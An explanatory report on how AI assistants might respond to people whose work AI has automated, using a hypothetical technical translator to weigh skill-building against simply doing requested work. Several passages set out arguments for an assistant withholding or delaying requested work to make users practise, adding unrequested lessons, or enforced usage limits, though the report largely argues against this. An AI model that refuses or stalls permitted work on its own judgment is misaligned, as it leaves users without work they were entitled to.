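# How an AI assistant should respond to users whose work it has automated

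## Who these users are and what they ask for

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system that answers requests and carries out tasks for a person. These systems now write, translate, program and draw well enough that some employers and clients give them work they used to pay people to do. The people who did that work often keep using the same assistants to do what remains of the job, learn something new, or get advice about what to do next. A *displaced user* is a user who has lost all or much of their work because an AI system now does it.

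The assistant could give such a person the finished work, coach them to do it themselves, or ask what they want to do now that the work has gone. A single reply matters little, but developers train one assistant for a very large number of people, so its *disposition*, a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, has effects more like a policy's than like those of one adviser's habits.

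### Four kinds of displaced user

Laid-off workers get the most news coverage. Their employer decides, or at least says, that software can do their job, and they lose their salary, colleagues and daily practice all at once. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply staff by 2030 and gave AI as one reason, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

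Freelancers rarely get notice that they are losing work to AI; their clients stop writing or offer less. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who sell design, code and writing on platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, sixteen reported that it was taking work away from freelancers, and thirteen did both. One woman who does online marketing asked a client why the offer was so low, and the client answered that AI could do the job too. The client could bring the price down with this claim without using AI. Only three participants described price pressure directly, and 25 of the 30 were students, so the interviews show how a freelancer can lose income to an assistant but not how often this happens.

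Some users keep their jobs but lose most of the work in them, because an assistant now produces it and they check it. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) traces this shift in translation and software. It came first to translation, as "post-editing", in which a translator repairs a machine's draft for less than a translation from scratch would have cost. In software, coding assistants now draft much of the code and developers review it. Checking can be harder than the old work because mistakes in fluent output are easy to miss. Translators in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) said they had gone from being responsible for whole texts to working on snippets without context. Rajpal's is a position paper and mostly concerns freelancers, who lack the training and code-review customs that salaried engineers have. Employees who only check work lose the same practice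 in producing it, though not necessarily the same pay.

Finally, some people automate their own work by choice. A 24-year-old student in Hasan's sample, who builds websites, leaves 40% of the code to ChatGPT and then edits the output. Someone who hands over most of their work this way keeps the income, at least for a while. Some people choose this more freely than others. Ten of Hasan's participants said that AI forced them to change or update their skills. Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind", in which each freelancer takes up the tools to stay ahead of the people AI replaces, while competitors and clients with the same tools push down the price of the work. Someone who automates by choice may well lose the client a few months later.

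### How much work people have lost to AI

The most quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. Human Resources Director reported that employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, or 28% of the month's total. From January to November they cited it for 142,393, about 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The firm has counted 214,218 such cuts since 2023. But total announced cuts fell to 692,510 for the year through November, 41% below 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

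These are employers' stated reasons, and announced cuts do not always become lost jobs. The monthly count also varies widely. It rose sixteenfold from 1,265 in October to November, which probably reflects the timing of a few large announcements more than the pace of automation.

Employers have motives to overstate the role of AI. One commentator in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* attributed some announcements of AI layoffs to spin for investors. Another described companies that cut staff in one product area to pay for another where they plan to use more AI. A worker who loses a job that way is not strictly a displaced user, since no AI system has taken over the tasks, but the cut may still be counted in the statistics as an AI layoff.

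Many workers also suspect that employers keep quiet about AI's role in layoffs. Human Resources Director's *AI layoffs shatter trust in corporate leadership* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 laid-off people by Resume Genius, a careers company. In the survey, 53% believed that automation had contributed to their dismissal. Employers had told 22% that it had, and the other 31% suspected it even though their employers gave a different reason. The most common official reasons were budget cuts and reorganisation. The suspicion could be right in many of these cases, but dismissed workers seldom get to see how the decision was made.

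Tangermann's *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (2026) cites a survey by researchers at the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, in which more than 90% of executives reported no impact of AI on their firm's employment over the past three years. An economist at Lightcast, a labour-market analytics firm, likewise said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that the labour data do not show AI replacing workers on a large scale. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

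The measured effects of AI on work vary widely across settings. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies available by September 2025. On a major freelance platform, demand for skills such as writing and translation fell 20% to 50% below its expected trend. US companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13%. In Denmark, the effects were less than 1%. The freelance data end in September 2023, when assistants could do far less than they can now, so the present effect may well be larger.

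The sources disagree partly because they count different events. Layoff announcements don't include freelancers who lose clients or graduates who can't find work, and employees whose jobs are reduced to checking drafts still count as employed. The Challenger figure could therefore overstate the number of layoffs caused by AI and still miss most of the people this report is about.

A user who says "AI took my job" may or may not be right about the cause, and the cause affects what the assistant should advise. If the employer blamed AI for what was really a budget cut, the user may find the same work elsewhere. The advice would change again where employers rehire after AI job cuts.

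### What people ask an assistant

These users mostly ask the assistant to do tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe Anthropic's analysis of millions of conversations with its assistant, Claude. Coding and writing made up nearly half of the use, and other professional tasks, such as data analysis and research, made up another third. Some users handed over an entire simple task, such as writing an email, while others criticised and refined the output over several turns.

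People also use assistants to learn. Rajpal writes that freelancers use generative AI to structure their study of unfamiliar skills but don't trust it as their main teacher, because its answers are inconsistent and take time to verify. Freelancers also now learn more to stay employable in the short term than to develop over years.

Less is known about the personal requests. In *Rejected for a job?*, written for the news site Digital Journal, Sandle (2026) reported survey findings that one in three job candidates tells an AI about a rejection before telling their partner, and that jobseekers ask chatbots for reassurance and whether the rejection was their own fault. The one-in-three figure is for rejected applicants, so it is weak evidence about people who have lost an occupation. Still, it makes it plausible that an assistant will often hear such news before anyone close to the person has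 had a chance to respond.

### One translator, three requests

A hypothetical 46-year-old translator has spent twenty years translating manuals for pumps and machine tools, mostly for one agency. The agency now uses an AI assistant to translate them and sends her a few drafts a month to correct. She belongs partly with the freelancers whose clients left and partly with those who now only check AI output.

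Her trade makes the case realistic. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) cites a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in which more than a third of the translators who responded had lost work to generative AI, and more than 40% reported a fall in the value of their income. Translating manuals is also more exposed to automation than creative work. One study in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues followed the rollout of Google Translate across language pairs and found that transactions for routine translation fell by 13% to 20%, while those for more creative translation held steady.

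She has an assistant of her own, and over a few weeks she makes three requests of it.

- "Translate this for me."
- "Should I keep my skill up?"
- "What do I do now?"

When she asks for the translation, she wants a result, and she is well able to judge it. Her question about the skill is partly a forecast of whether anyone will pay for it in five years, and partly a question only she can answer, which is whether she would want the skill if nobody paid for it. "What do I do now?" could be a request for help with a job search or for *purpose advice*, which is advice about what to do with one's life or time.

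Four terms help describe what may happen to her. *Reliance* is using the assistant for something instead of doing it oneself, whether or not one still could. If she pastes in a chapter on a busy Friday, she relies on the assistant, but this need not have any lasting effect on her. *Dependence* is reliance that she could no longer give up without serious loss. She would be dependent if she could no longer translate the chapter herself. She would also be dependent, even with her skill intact, if agencies set their rates by the speed of someone working with an assistant, so that she could not earn a living without one. Hasan's freelancers describe something close to this, with prices falling as tasks became quicker.

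*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill that a person once had. Suppose that after three years of correcting drafts she sits down with a manual and no assistant, and her work is slower and worse than it used to be. That drop in her *unassisted performance*, meaning how well she does the task without the assistant, is evidence of deskilling. She could fail to notice it because her output with the assistant might be better than ever.

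*Never-skilling* is failing to acquire a skill because the assistant did the practice. It cannot happen to her in technical translation, which she learned long ago. It could happen to a new recruit at the agency who has only ever corrected machine drafts, or to her if she took up programming and let the assistant write every exercise. Hasan points to the same risk for freelancers as a group, since AI takes over the basic tasks that beginners learn from.

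### Four views of a good response

One view is that the assistant should build up the translator's own skills, so that she can do more without it than she could before. Another is that it should do the work she asks for well and accept her reliance on it. A third is that it should help her find a purpose, because she has lost more than income. The last is that it should do what she would approve of after thinking the matter over, well informed and without pressure.

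The views first differ on the simplest requests. If she asks for a chapter to be translated, an assistant built to strengthen her competence might suggest that she draft the hard passages first, whereas one built to do the work would return the translated chapter. An assistant guided by her reflective endorsement could do either, depending on whether she would later be glad of the practice. A developer could also combine views, for example by having the assistant translate without comment and discuss purpose only when she asks what to do now.

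Much of the dispute depends on facts. If using an assistant does not erode a skill, or if an hour's practice a week is enough to preserve it, there is little reason to interrupt a user's work with lessons. If the skill does fade, it matters whether she will ever need it again, either for paid work or to catch the assistant's mistakes. People may need to feel competent in order to do well, but that feeling might come from gardening or singing in a choir rather than from the trade they have lost. Job loss can harm people psychologically, and the case for offering advice about purpose depends on how much of the harm comes from losing the income and how much from losing the activity. Studying retired people and lottery winners can help separate the two, because they can stop working without becoming poor. Reflective endorsement is hard to apply as a standard because an assistant may not be able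 to tell from a few lines of text what a stranger would approve of after long thought.

Even if research settled all of this and showed that she would be better off translating by hand for an hour a day, someone would still have to decide whether an assistant may press her to do so when she has asked for a translation. People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether *paternalism*, overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good, is justified.

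## Building up the user's own competence

The case for this view starts from what a good mentor does. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian et al., 2026) describes a student who keeps bringing coding problems to a mentor. The mentor walks through the solutions until he sees that the student is learning to rely on help rather than to code. A good mentor then stops solving problems and talks about practice. The best collaborators "know when *not* to help", whereas AI assistants rarely refuse and answer almost any question at once. In the paper's experiments, people who had used an assistant for a few minutes did worse without it than people who had never had one.

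In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) attribute AI assistants' habit of answering instantly to their training. Developers tune assistants to be helpful, which in practice has meant finishing the task with as little user involvement as possible. When they asked DeepSeek V3.2 for a recipe, Chalkidis and Søgaard got a long answer without being asked anything first. They argue that a user who only writes prompts and checks results risks becoming "the actual assistant of the AI system".

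They also argue that hardly anyone in the field has considered this downside. They searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling. A keyword search misses some papers, but probably not enough to change this conclusion.

A mentor has agreed to teach someone who has asked to learn, so the mentor comparison fits a student better than it fits the translator who pastes in a chapter. She has not asked to be taught, and she would find it odd if a colleague told her to try it herself first. Liu and colleagues care about fractions partly because students need them to learn algebra, but the translator, who is 46 and works on pump manuals, is not preparing for a later course. Anyone who applies the argument to her has to show that her skill is still worth having.

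A skill could be worth having because someone will pay for it, because someone must supervise the AI, because the AI may fail or its owner may withdraw it, or because the user enjoys the work. One of these reasons can apply without the others, and they don't all favour the same skill.

### Pay, and what rehired workers do

Some employers who cut jobs because of AI have since hired people again, which suggests that they will still pay for at least some of the skills they let go. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In early 2024 it launched a customer-service chatbot that it said did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality", and that it was recruiting people again.

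Klarna's return to hiring people was smaller than the headlines suggested. It began with two freelance agents, according to Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, and a spokesperson said the company would still not replace employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* adds that Siemiatkowski, the CEO, hoped the new agents, who work remotely and choose their hours, would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna used through outside contractors. Finextra reported that Klarna had earlier shrunk from 5,000 employees to 3,800 through attrition, so it had few dismissed workers to invite back. Siemiatkowski still expects the staff to fall from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Munis (2026), in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*.

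Ford offers stronger evidence. Charles Poon, who runs its vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had wrongly believed it could bring in AI and still get a high-quality product. Experienced engineers had left before anyone had built their knowledge into the automated systems, and Ford brought in 350 veterans to fix the resulting problems. The Next Web's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026) reports that Ford rehired some of the 350, hired others for the first time and promoted the rest, and that Poon was vague about why the earlier engineers had left. In a statement quoted by Motor1, Ford mentions only "internal promotions or new talent". So fewer than 350 people got an old job back, perhaps far fewer.

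Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality. It had also set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests, so the improvement can't be credited to the veterans alone.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are fairly common among companies that made cuts. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, based on the staffing firm's survey of more than 2,000 hiring managers, reports that three in ten employers removed positions after adopting AI and later restored them. In the firm's Canadian survey, 34% of employers who had cut jobs during early adoption later restored them, according to Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* Robert Half's numbers warrant some care because staffing firms earn money when companies hire. Hong (2026), in *'AI rebounding'*, reports that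 employers are asking back nearly 20% of the US workers they replaced, and that these workers now want higher pay and more job security.

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire. But only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders it surveyed had reduced their staff because of AI, so the forecast may cover a fairly small group of companies. An executive at SHL, a firm that makes employment tests, said in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (2026) that companies whose shareholders liked the cuts tend to undo them quietly.

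It is harder to tell whether rehired people do their old work. Ford's veterans mostly have new duties. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that they train junior staff, reprogram AI tools that performed badly, and run compulsory weekly design reviews to find faults before a part reaches the factory. Klarna's agents still talk to customers, but under looser employment terms. Gartner expects rehired staff to perform similar functions under different job titles. Robert Half's surveys count restored positions, not the tasks they involve, so a manager could report a job as restored even if it now consists of checking AI output. The reasons employers gave most often for restoring jobs were that the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected and that it failed to reproduce what long-serving staff knew about the company.

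The translator's prospects look worse than those of a Ford engineer, because her agency just sends her less work and has no abolished post to restore. If its customers complained about the manuals, it would probably pay her to correct more drafts before paying her to translate from scratch, since correction costs less. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) lists translation among the roles that companies reduced, and notes that new jobs managing AI made up for only part of the loss. She may well still be paid for her knowledge of pumps, but may not be for her speed at producing a first draft. These reversals are also mostly a response to how the tools of 2024 and 2025 performed, so better tools could remove some of the work that employers have just restored.

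The first objection to the view, that teaching someone an obsolete skill wastes their time, is strongest here. It is right about pay. If she spends an hour a day drafting manuals by hand, she can't use that hour to learn something that people still buy. An assistant concerned with her income would coach her in a related skill or help her look for work. But it shouldn't be too sure which skills are obsolete, because Ford's managers knew their own business and still misjudged what they could do without. The objection also assumes that pay is the only reason to keep a skill.

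### Supervising the machine

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a 2025 study of the company's own engineers, describes a "paradox of supervision". Engineers have to check the code Claude writes because some of it will be wrong, but they learn to spot mistakes by writing and debugging a lot of code themselves. If they now write much less, that ability may fade and they may miss more mistakes. As Claude gets better at routine work, engineers get less practice, and the mistakes that remain are likely to be subtle. Some engineers said they occasionally did a task without Claude to stay sharp. The study relies heavily on self-reports from employees of one AI company, so it is better evidence that engineers worry about losing their skills than that they are losing them.

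The same is true of the translator's work. Some pumps must never start against a closed discharge valve, because the pressure rises until something bursts. If a machine draft says "closed" where the original says "open", the sentence still reads well. The translator would notice the error because she knows how the pump works. A recruit who had only corrected drafts might miss it, and the agency would learn of it only when a customer reported it.

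For her, supervision is a better reason than pay to keep the skill, since checking drafts is the job she still has. But this reason depends on checking and producing drawing on the same ability, and they may do so only in part. Many good editors could not have written the books they edit. Correcting drafts also keeps her reading the source text closely, which might preserve what she needs without any drafting practice. And her supervision is worth paying for only while she catches errors that the assistant, or a second assistant checking the first, would miss.

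In fifteen years the translator may have retired, but the agency will still need someone who can supervise, and that person has to learn somewhere. Ford has its veterans teach younger engineers for this reason. But 35% of the hiring managers whom Robert Half surveyed said they now put more emphasis on experienced staff than on beginners. The paradox of supervision is therefore a stronger argument for coaching the recruit than for coaching the translator.

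### When the machine fails or its owner withdraws it

A user can also fall back on her own skill if the assistant goes offline, if its developer raises the price or retires the model she is used to, or if a customer forbids her to upload confidential drawings.

The value of being able to work without the assistant depends on how much harm a delay would do. A hospital interpreter on a night shift needs to manage without it immediately. A translator working on a pump manual can usually wait until the afternoon, and if one company's assistant is down, she can open another's. She would need to translate by hand for a customer who bans AI, but one such customer may not justify years of practice. The skill alone also wouldn't protect her income in a long outage if agencies had already cut their rates to reflect how fast translators work with AI.

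The argument is stronger for a whole trade than for one member of it. Ford let expertise leave and then found that it needed it. The company spent three years bringing in the 350 veterans, and by mid-2024 recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year. Customers could face something similar if every technical translator stopped practising. But a trade can keep a fallback with only a fraction of its members in practice, so a professional body or a government has a reason to pay some people to keep practising, while an assistant has little reason to press this woman to do it unpaid.

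### Doing the work for its own sake

The last reason doesn't depend on any weakness in the AI. Siemiatkowski believes AI could do every job, including his own, but he has called his work "a super important part of who I am" and said he finds the thought of it becoming unnecessary gloomy. Chalkidis and Søgaard, drawing on the philosopher Avigail Ferdman, say over-reliance takes away the meaning people get from mastering a skill, which they count as a separate loss from the ability itself. Psychologists who think people need to feel competent would expect some loss of this kind.

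What the translator liked about her work matters here. She may have enjoyed finding the one phrase that a mechanic in another country would understand at a glance. Or she may have found pump manuals dull for twenty years but liked being good at something, the agency's staff, or the money. If she loved the language, she might be happier translating poems that no one will pay for, without using an assistant. An assistant can't tell which of these is true from a request to translate a chapter, so it would have to ask.

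Satisfaction also answers part of the objection about obsolete skills. People still find it worthwhile to learn to sail or bake bread, even though engines and factories can do the work and they don't plan to earn a living from it. But someone who practises for pleasure can stop when the pleasure stops, so satisfaction is a poor basis for an assistant to insist on anything.

### What the assistant would do

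This view relies on *scaffolding*, in which a helper leaves part of the work to the learner and withdraws help as the learner improves. Suppose the translator decides to learn enough programming to write a small script that searches a draft for inconsistent terms, such as a part called a "gasket" on one page and a "seal" on the next. She asks the assistant to help.

The assistant would first ask her to attempt the script, either by writing a few lines of code or by describing in words what it should do. Her attempt would show what she already understands, so the assistant wouldn't explain basics she knows from her work, such as what a file is.

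Next it would give hints. If her script stops after the first mismatch, the assistant could point to the line and ask what happens after the script finds one. It would give the full answer only if she stayed stuck. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants who said they had used the assistant for hints did about as well afterwards as people who had never had it, while those who took direct answers did worse. But participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

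Then it would withdraw help. On the second script it might stay quiet until she asked, and on the third it might only run her code and report whether it worked. This is the step an assistant is most likely to get wrong. If it starts each conversation afresh, it can't remember what she could do last week, as a human tutor would, so it will either keep explaining things she knows or leave her alone too early.

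Finally, it would suggest related skills that build on what she knows and that someone still needs. She could write manuals in her own language, manage a manufacturer's approved terms, or check translated safety instructions against the machine. Robert Half reports steady demand for people who can interpret and validate AI output, which gives this approach some support.

Chalkidis and Søgaard propose something close to the first two steps as a general habit, which they call "critical AI feedback". They gave DeepSeek a short instruction to balance fulfilling requests against protecting the user's cognitive abilities, and to prefer asking questions to giving long answers. When asked again for a recipe, it responded with questions that the user might have to check the fridge to answer. They tried this on three toy examples and say that someone still has to test whether it helps.

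People may also find unrequested lessons condescending. Someone who asks for a recipe may just want dinner. A translator with a Friday deadline knows more about technical translation than almost anyone who might coach her, and asking her to try the first paragraph herself would treat her as a beginner. She might reasonably switch to a competitor's assistant, and then she would get no practice anyway.

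Defenders of the view can fairly reply that they never proposed a lesson with every answer. Chalkidis and Søgaard want the assistant to prompt reflection "occasionally", and a mentor's skill is largely in choosing when to do so. An assistant could translate the chapter in full, mention once that she could draft the hard passages herself next time, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. This avoids most of the insult, but it also gives up much of what made the mentor effective, because the mentor in the story stops solving the problems.

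A harder case is when the user's unassisted work has become worse without her noticing. If the assistant had evidence of this, such as passages she had drafted without help a year apart, it could tell her and let her decide what to do about it. An expert can accept a fact about her work more easily than an exercise she didn't ask for.

### Study modes

AI companies already offer optional modes that work roughly like this. In 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude, at first for universities. In all three, the assistant breaks a problem into steps, asks the learner questions and gives hints before solutions. Anthropic's version for programmers can leave short pieces of a program for the user to write. OpenAI said it built study mode by giving its existing model special instructions, so the same model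 can serve as both the ordinary assistant and the tutor.

A tutoring mode differs from a default mainly in that the user has to choose it and can leave it just as easily. It isn't condescending, because the user has asked to be taught, but it mostly reaches people who already want to learn. Liu and colleagues expect Socratic assistants, which teach by asking questions, to help only "at the margins", and they call such measures "band-aids" because the temptation to hand over the work remains. In their second experiment, participants could ask the assistant for anything, and 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. These participants were paid a few dollars to do fractions online and had nothing to gain from learning, so a translator who is paying for her own retraining may well behave differently.

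A teaching default would reach everyone, but Chalkidis and Søgaard doubt that companies will adopt one voluntarily. An assistant that asks questions seems worse to a customer in a hurry, and one that encourages people to use it less reduces its maker's revenue. Chalkidis and Søgaard call for public information campaigns and regulation, and are open to enforced limits on use to protect the most vulnerable, such as adolescents who use assistants heavily. Such a limit would make the translator miss her Friday deadline and, before long, lose the agency.

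A developer could more modestly have the ordinary assistant offer the study mode when a user's own words call for it. The assistant would offer it to a user who asks "Should I keep my skill up?" or to someone who has just lost most of her work and asks a first question about programming. If a user says "Translate this for me", the assistant would just return the translated chapter.

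## Doing the work and accepting reliance

The translator relies on a baker for bread, a doctor for prescriptions and a solicitor to handle the sale of her house. She couldn't do most of this work herself, and nobody thinks she should learn. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces parts of an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who uses the old example that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, saw millers, miners, chemists and lacquerers. If she can depend on strangers for pencils and medicine, anyone who thinks she shouldn't depend on an assistant to translate pump manuals has to explain why.

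Drafting by hand for an hour a day would also take her about 250 hours a year, or six working weeks. She may want that time for paid work, her family or nothing in particular. She is an adult and can choose to let a skill go, just as she can choose to stop playing the piano.

The blogger carlolc, in *No, AI won't deskill students*, argues that students will mostly learn the skills they still need. If the AI is bad at a task, a student who relies on it gets a low mark and has a reason to learn. If the AI is good at the task, the student no longer needs the skill, much as hardly anyone now needs long division. The harm comes when a student still needs a skill but lax marking hides this until it is too late to learn. In technical translation, customers judge the work, but a manual that gives the wrong valve position may sit on a shelf for two years before anyone follows it. The translator could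 therefore need a skill for a long time without finding out.

### What her hour is worth

Economists have a more general argument for handing work over. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies *comparative advantage*, an idea David Ricardo formalised in 1817, to AI. A master weaver can do everything faster than an apprentice, including winding bobbins, but still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice because winding them would take time away from weaving. The apprentice has a comparative advantage in winding, meaning the apprentice gives up less other work to do it than the weaver would. The same reasoning applies to people and AI systems because a person's time and an AI system's compute (the computing capacity it runs on) are both limited.

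Suppose a manual needs drafting and also raises queries, such as whether two part names refer to the same valve. With invented numbers, the translator and an hour of the assistant's compute compare like this:

| In one hour | Pages drafted | or queries settled | Pages given up per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Assistant | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The assistant is better at both tasks, but settling four queries means it drafts 40 fewer pages, while she would draft only two fewer. Her hour is now better used on the queries, because the agency gets 38 more pages when she settles them and the assistant does the drafting.

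This shows how the agency should divide the work, but not how much it will pay her. The assistant could settle her four queries in 0.4 hours. If an hour of compute costs $50, the agency can get the same result for $20, so it has no reason to pay her more. If the price of compute falls to $5, her hour is worth at most $2 to the agency, even though she still has the comparative advantage in queries. She can charge more only for something the assistant can't do, such as talking to the manufacturer's engineer if the engineer will only talk to a person.

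Econlib concedes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains. It cites a 2025 model by Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the compute needed to replicate human skills. It also reports that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Econlib expects compute to stay scarce because chips are approaching physical limits and demand grows as prices fall. But it also estimates that chips could become about 140 times denser, and in the example a tenfold fall in price is enough to make her hour nearly worthless.

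Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard model in which output is Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, A is the level of technology, and a and b are fractions. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a·A·Lᵃ⁻¹·Kᵇ. Because a − 1 is negative, more labour lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too. If a is one half, for example, quadrupling labour alone halves the wage. An AI that could replace any worker would count as a huge addition to labour. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, although people might then live on dividends or welfare. *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates the point with horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before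 the car.

Barnett forecasts AI that can do every job, but the translator can still look for work in other trades. Even so, an assistant that takes over her drafting shouldn't tell her that people will always have something to do, because that could be true even if the work paid only two dollars an hour.

### Work she couldn't do before

She might earn more if she could do new kinds of work by relying on the assistant. The economist Autor (2024) argues that AI could let more workers take on tasks now reserved for doctors, lawyers and software engineers, provided they have the necessary basic training.

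In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked software developers at Microsoft whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) analyses 331 answers. In 36.9% of them, developers described work that they had lacked the skill or capacity to do, or that had never been worth the effort. One had previously depended on colleagues for data analysis. Another spent an hour using AI to write a script that saved 80 hours of tedious website updates. Writing it unaided would have taken about 30 hours, which the developer couldn't justify, so nobody would ever have made the updates. A further 12.4% of answers described new kinds of work created by AI, such as directing AI agents, but 45% described only familiar work done faster.

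About half of the answers fit the claim that reliance can widen what a person does. But they are self-reports, and only 8.9% of the 4,000 developers invited replied. Choudhuri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had sped them up. The respondents had jobs at a company that builds AI, so their employer was already paying for whatever new work they took on, whereas a displaced user would have to find someone to pay for it.

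The translator could still benefit in the same way if the assistant accepted her reliance and wrote her script for finding inconsistent part names without teaching her to program. She can test the script on a draft where she already knows the mismatches. Choudhuri and colleagues warn of a "hollow orchestrator", who can't do such checks and keeps the job title while approving work they can no longer follow. The translator runs little risk of this with a part-name script, but much more if she takes on contracts in a language she can't read.

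### Notebooks, calculators and satellite navigation

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, question whether a tool someone relies on is separate from the person. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. One objection is that someone could take the notebook away. Clark and Chalmers answer that Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk, and that it is enough for the information to be there when she needs it.

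"The Extended Mind" adds that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. If that applied to the translator's assistant, withholding the chapter to make her practise would be like hiding Otto's notebook.

But the assistant fits their conditions badly. Otto consults his notebook constantly, can reach it easily, trusts it automatically, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. (Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the last condition is necessary.) A glossary the translator had built over twenty years would meet all these conditions, but a new machine draft wouldn't, because she has never approved its sentences and would be unwise to trust them unread. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) concludes that someone who uses a language model well consults it without it becoming part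 of their mind.

A weaker claim still holds. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that even if a system only supports a person's thinking, anyone who disrupts that support needs a justification proportionate to the loss. The user can also often judge better than an institution whether the reliance helps or harms. That seems true of whether the translator misses drafting, but less so of whether her drafting has got worse.

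Evidence on how earlier tools affected people's skills is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. They also cite a study of satellite navigation, in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. People with a poor sense of direction may use navigation more, so some of that difference may have existed before they began using it.

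The settings may explain part of the contrast. Students used calculators in lessons where a teacher was still teaching mathematics, whereas a driver who follows directions doesn't need to learn the route. A translator who pastes in a chapter is more like the driver. Margondai and colleagues add that older tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI takes over composition. They describe the idea that this makes generative AI more harmful as a hypothesis with limited support.

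Even a real loss of skill isn't always harmful. Plenty of drivers would accept a worse memory for streets if it meant arriving on time. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) suggest that handing tasks to AI may erode particular skills while leaving basic cognitive abilities largely intact. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) therefore proposes protecting only "fundamental" skills, and contrasts using a robot vacuum cleaner with asking a language model whom to date. Translating pump manuals seems closer to vacuuming, at least for a translator who has lost interest in the work.

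### Permitting, failing to warn, and encouraging

An assistant permits reliance when it translates a chapter for a user because she asked. The case against paternalism is strong here because the assistant knows little about her life, she lives with the consequences if it guesses wrong, and the decision is hers. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a principle of this kind in a *specification*, a developer's written statement of how its assistant is meant to behave. If a request carries risks the person may not have considered, the assistant should make them clear and then respect the person's choice.

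The translator's choice to rely on the assistant may not be entirely free. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) describes employers that treat AI use as a basic expectation, and a practice called "tokenmaxxing", in which workers have an incentive to use AI as much as possible whether or not it improves the work. The agency she works for might set its deadlines on the assumption that she uses an assistant. That weakens the claim that she chose to rely on it, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to refuse, because refusing would leave her with the same deadline and no chapter.

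The principle in *SIGMA* does count against failing to warn her. Suppose she says she is about to drop her last customer who pays for translation by hand. An assistant could point out that this would end her regular practice and could be hard to reverse, and then help her write the letter to the customer. If it knows this and keeps quiet, it hasn't respected her choice, because she may not know what she is choosing.

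*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) gives a reason to warn early.

It models two quantities that change together: a learner's skill and their tendency to delegate work to AI. The learner compares their own results with the AI-assisted ones and delegates more when the AI's look better. They then practise less, their skill falls, and the AI looks better still. Small differences at the start can lead one person to keep a skill and another to lose it, even if nobody intends either result. In the model, a more capable AI leads more people to the low-skill outcome, after a longer period of apparent gains. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds that whole populations can be trapped in a similar way, with eroded skills locking people into widespread AI use. These mathematical models describe how a series of sensible choices could lead someone to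 an outcome she would never have chosen, but experiments have to show how fast real skills fade.

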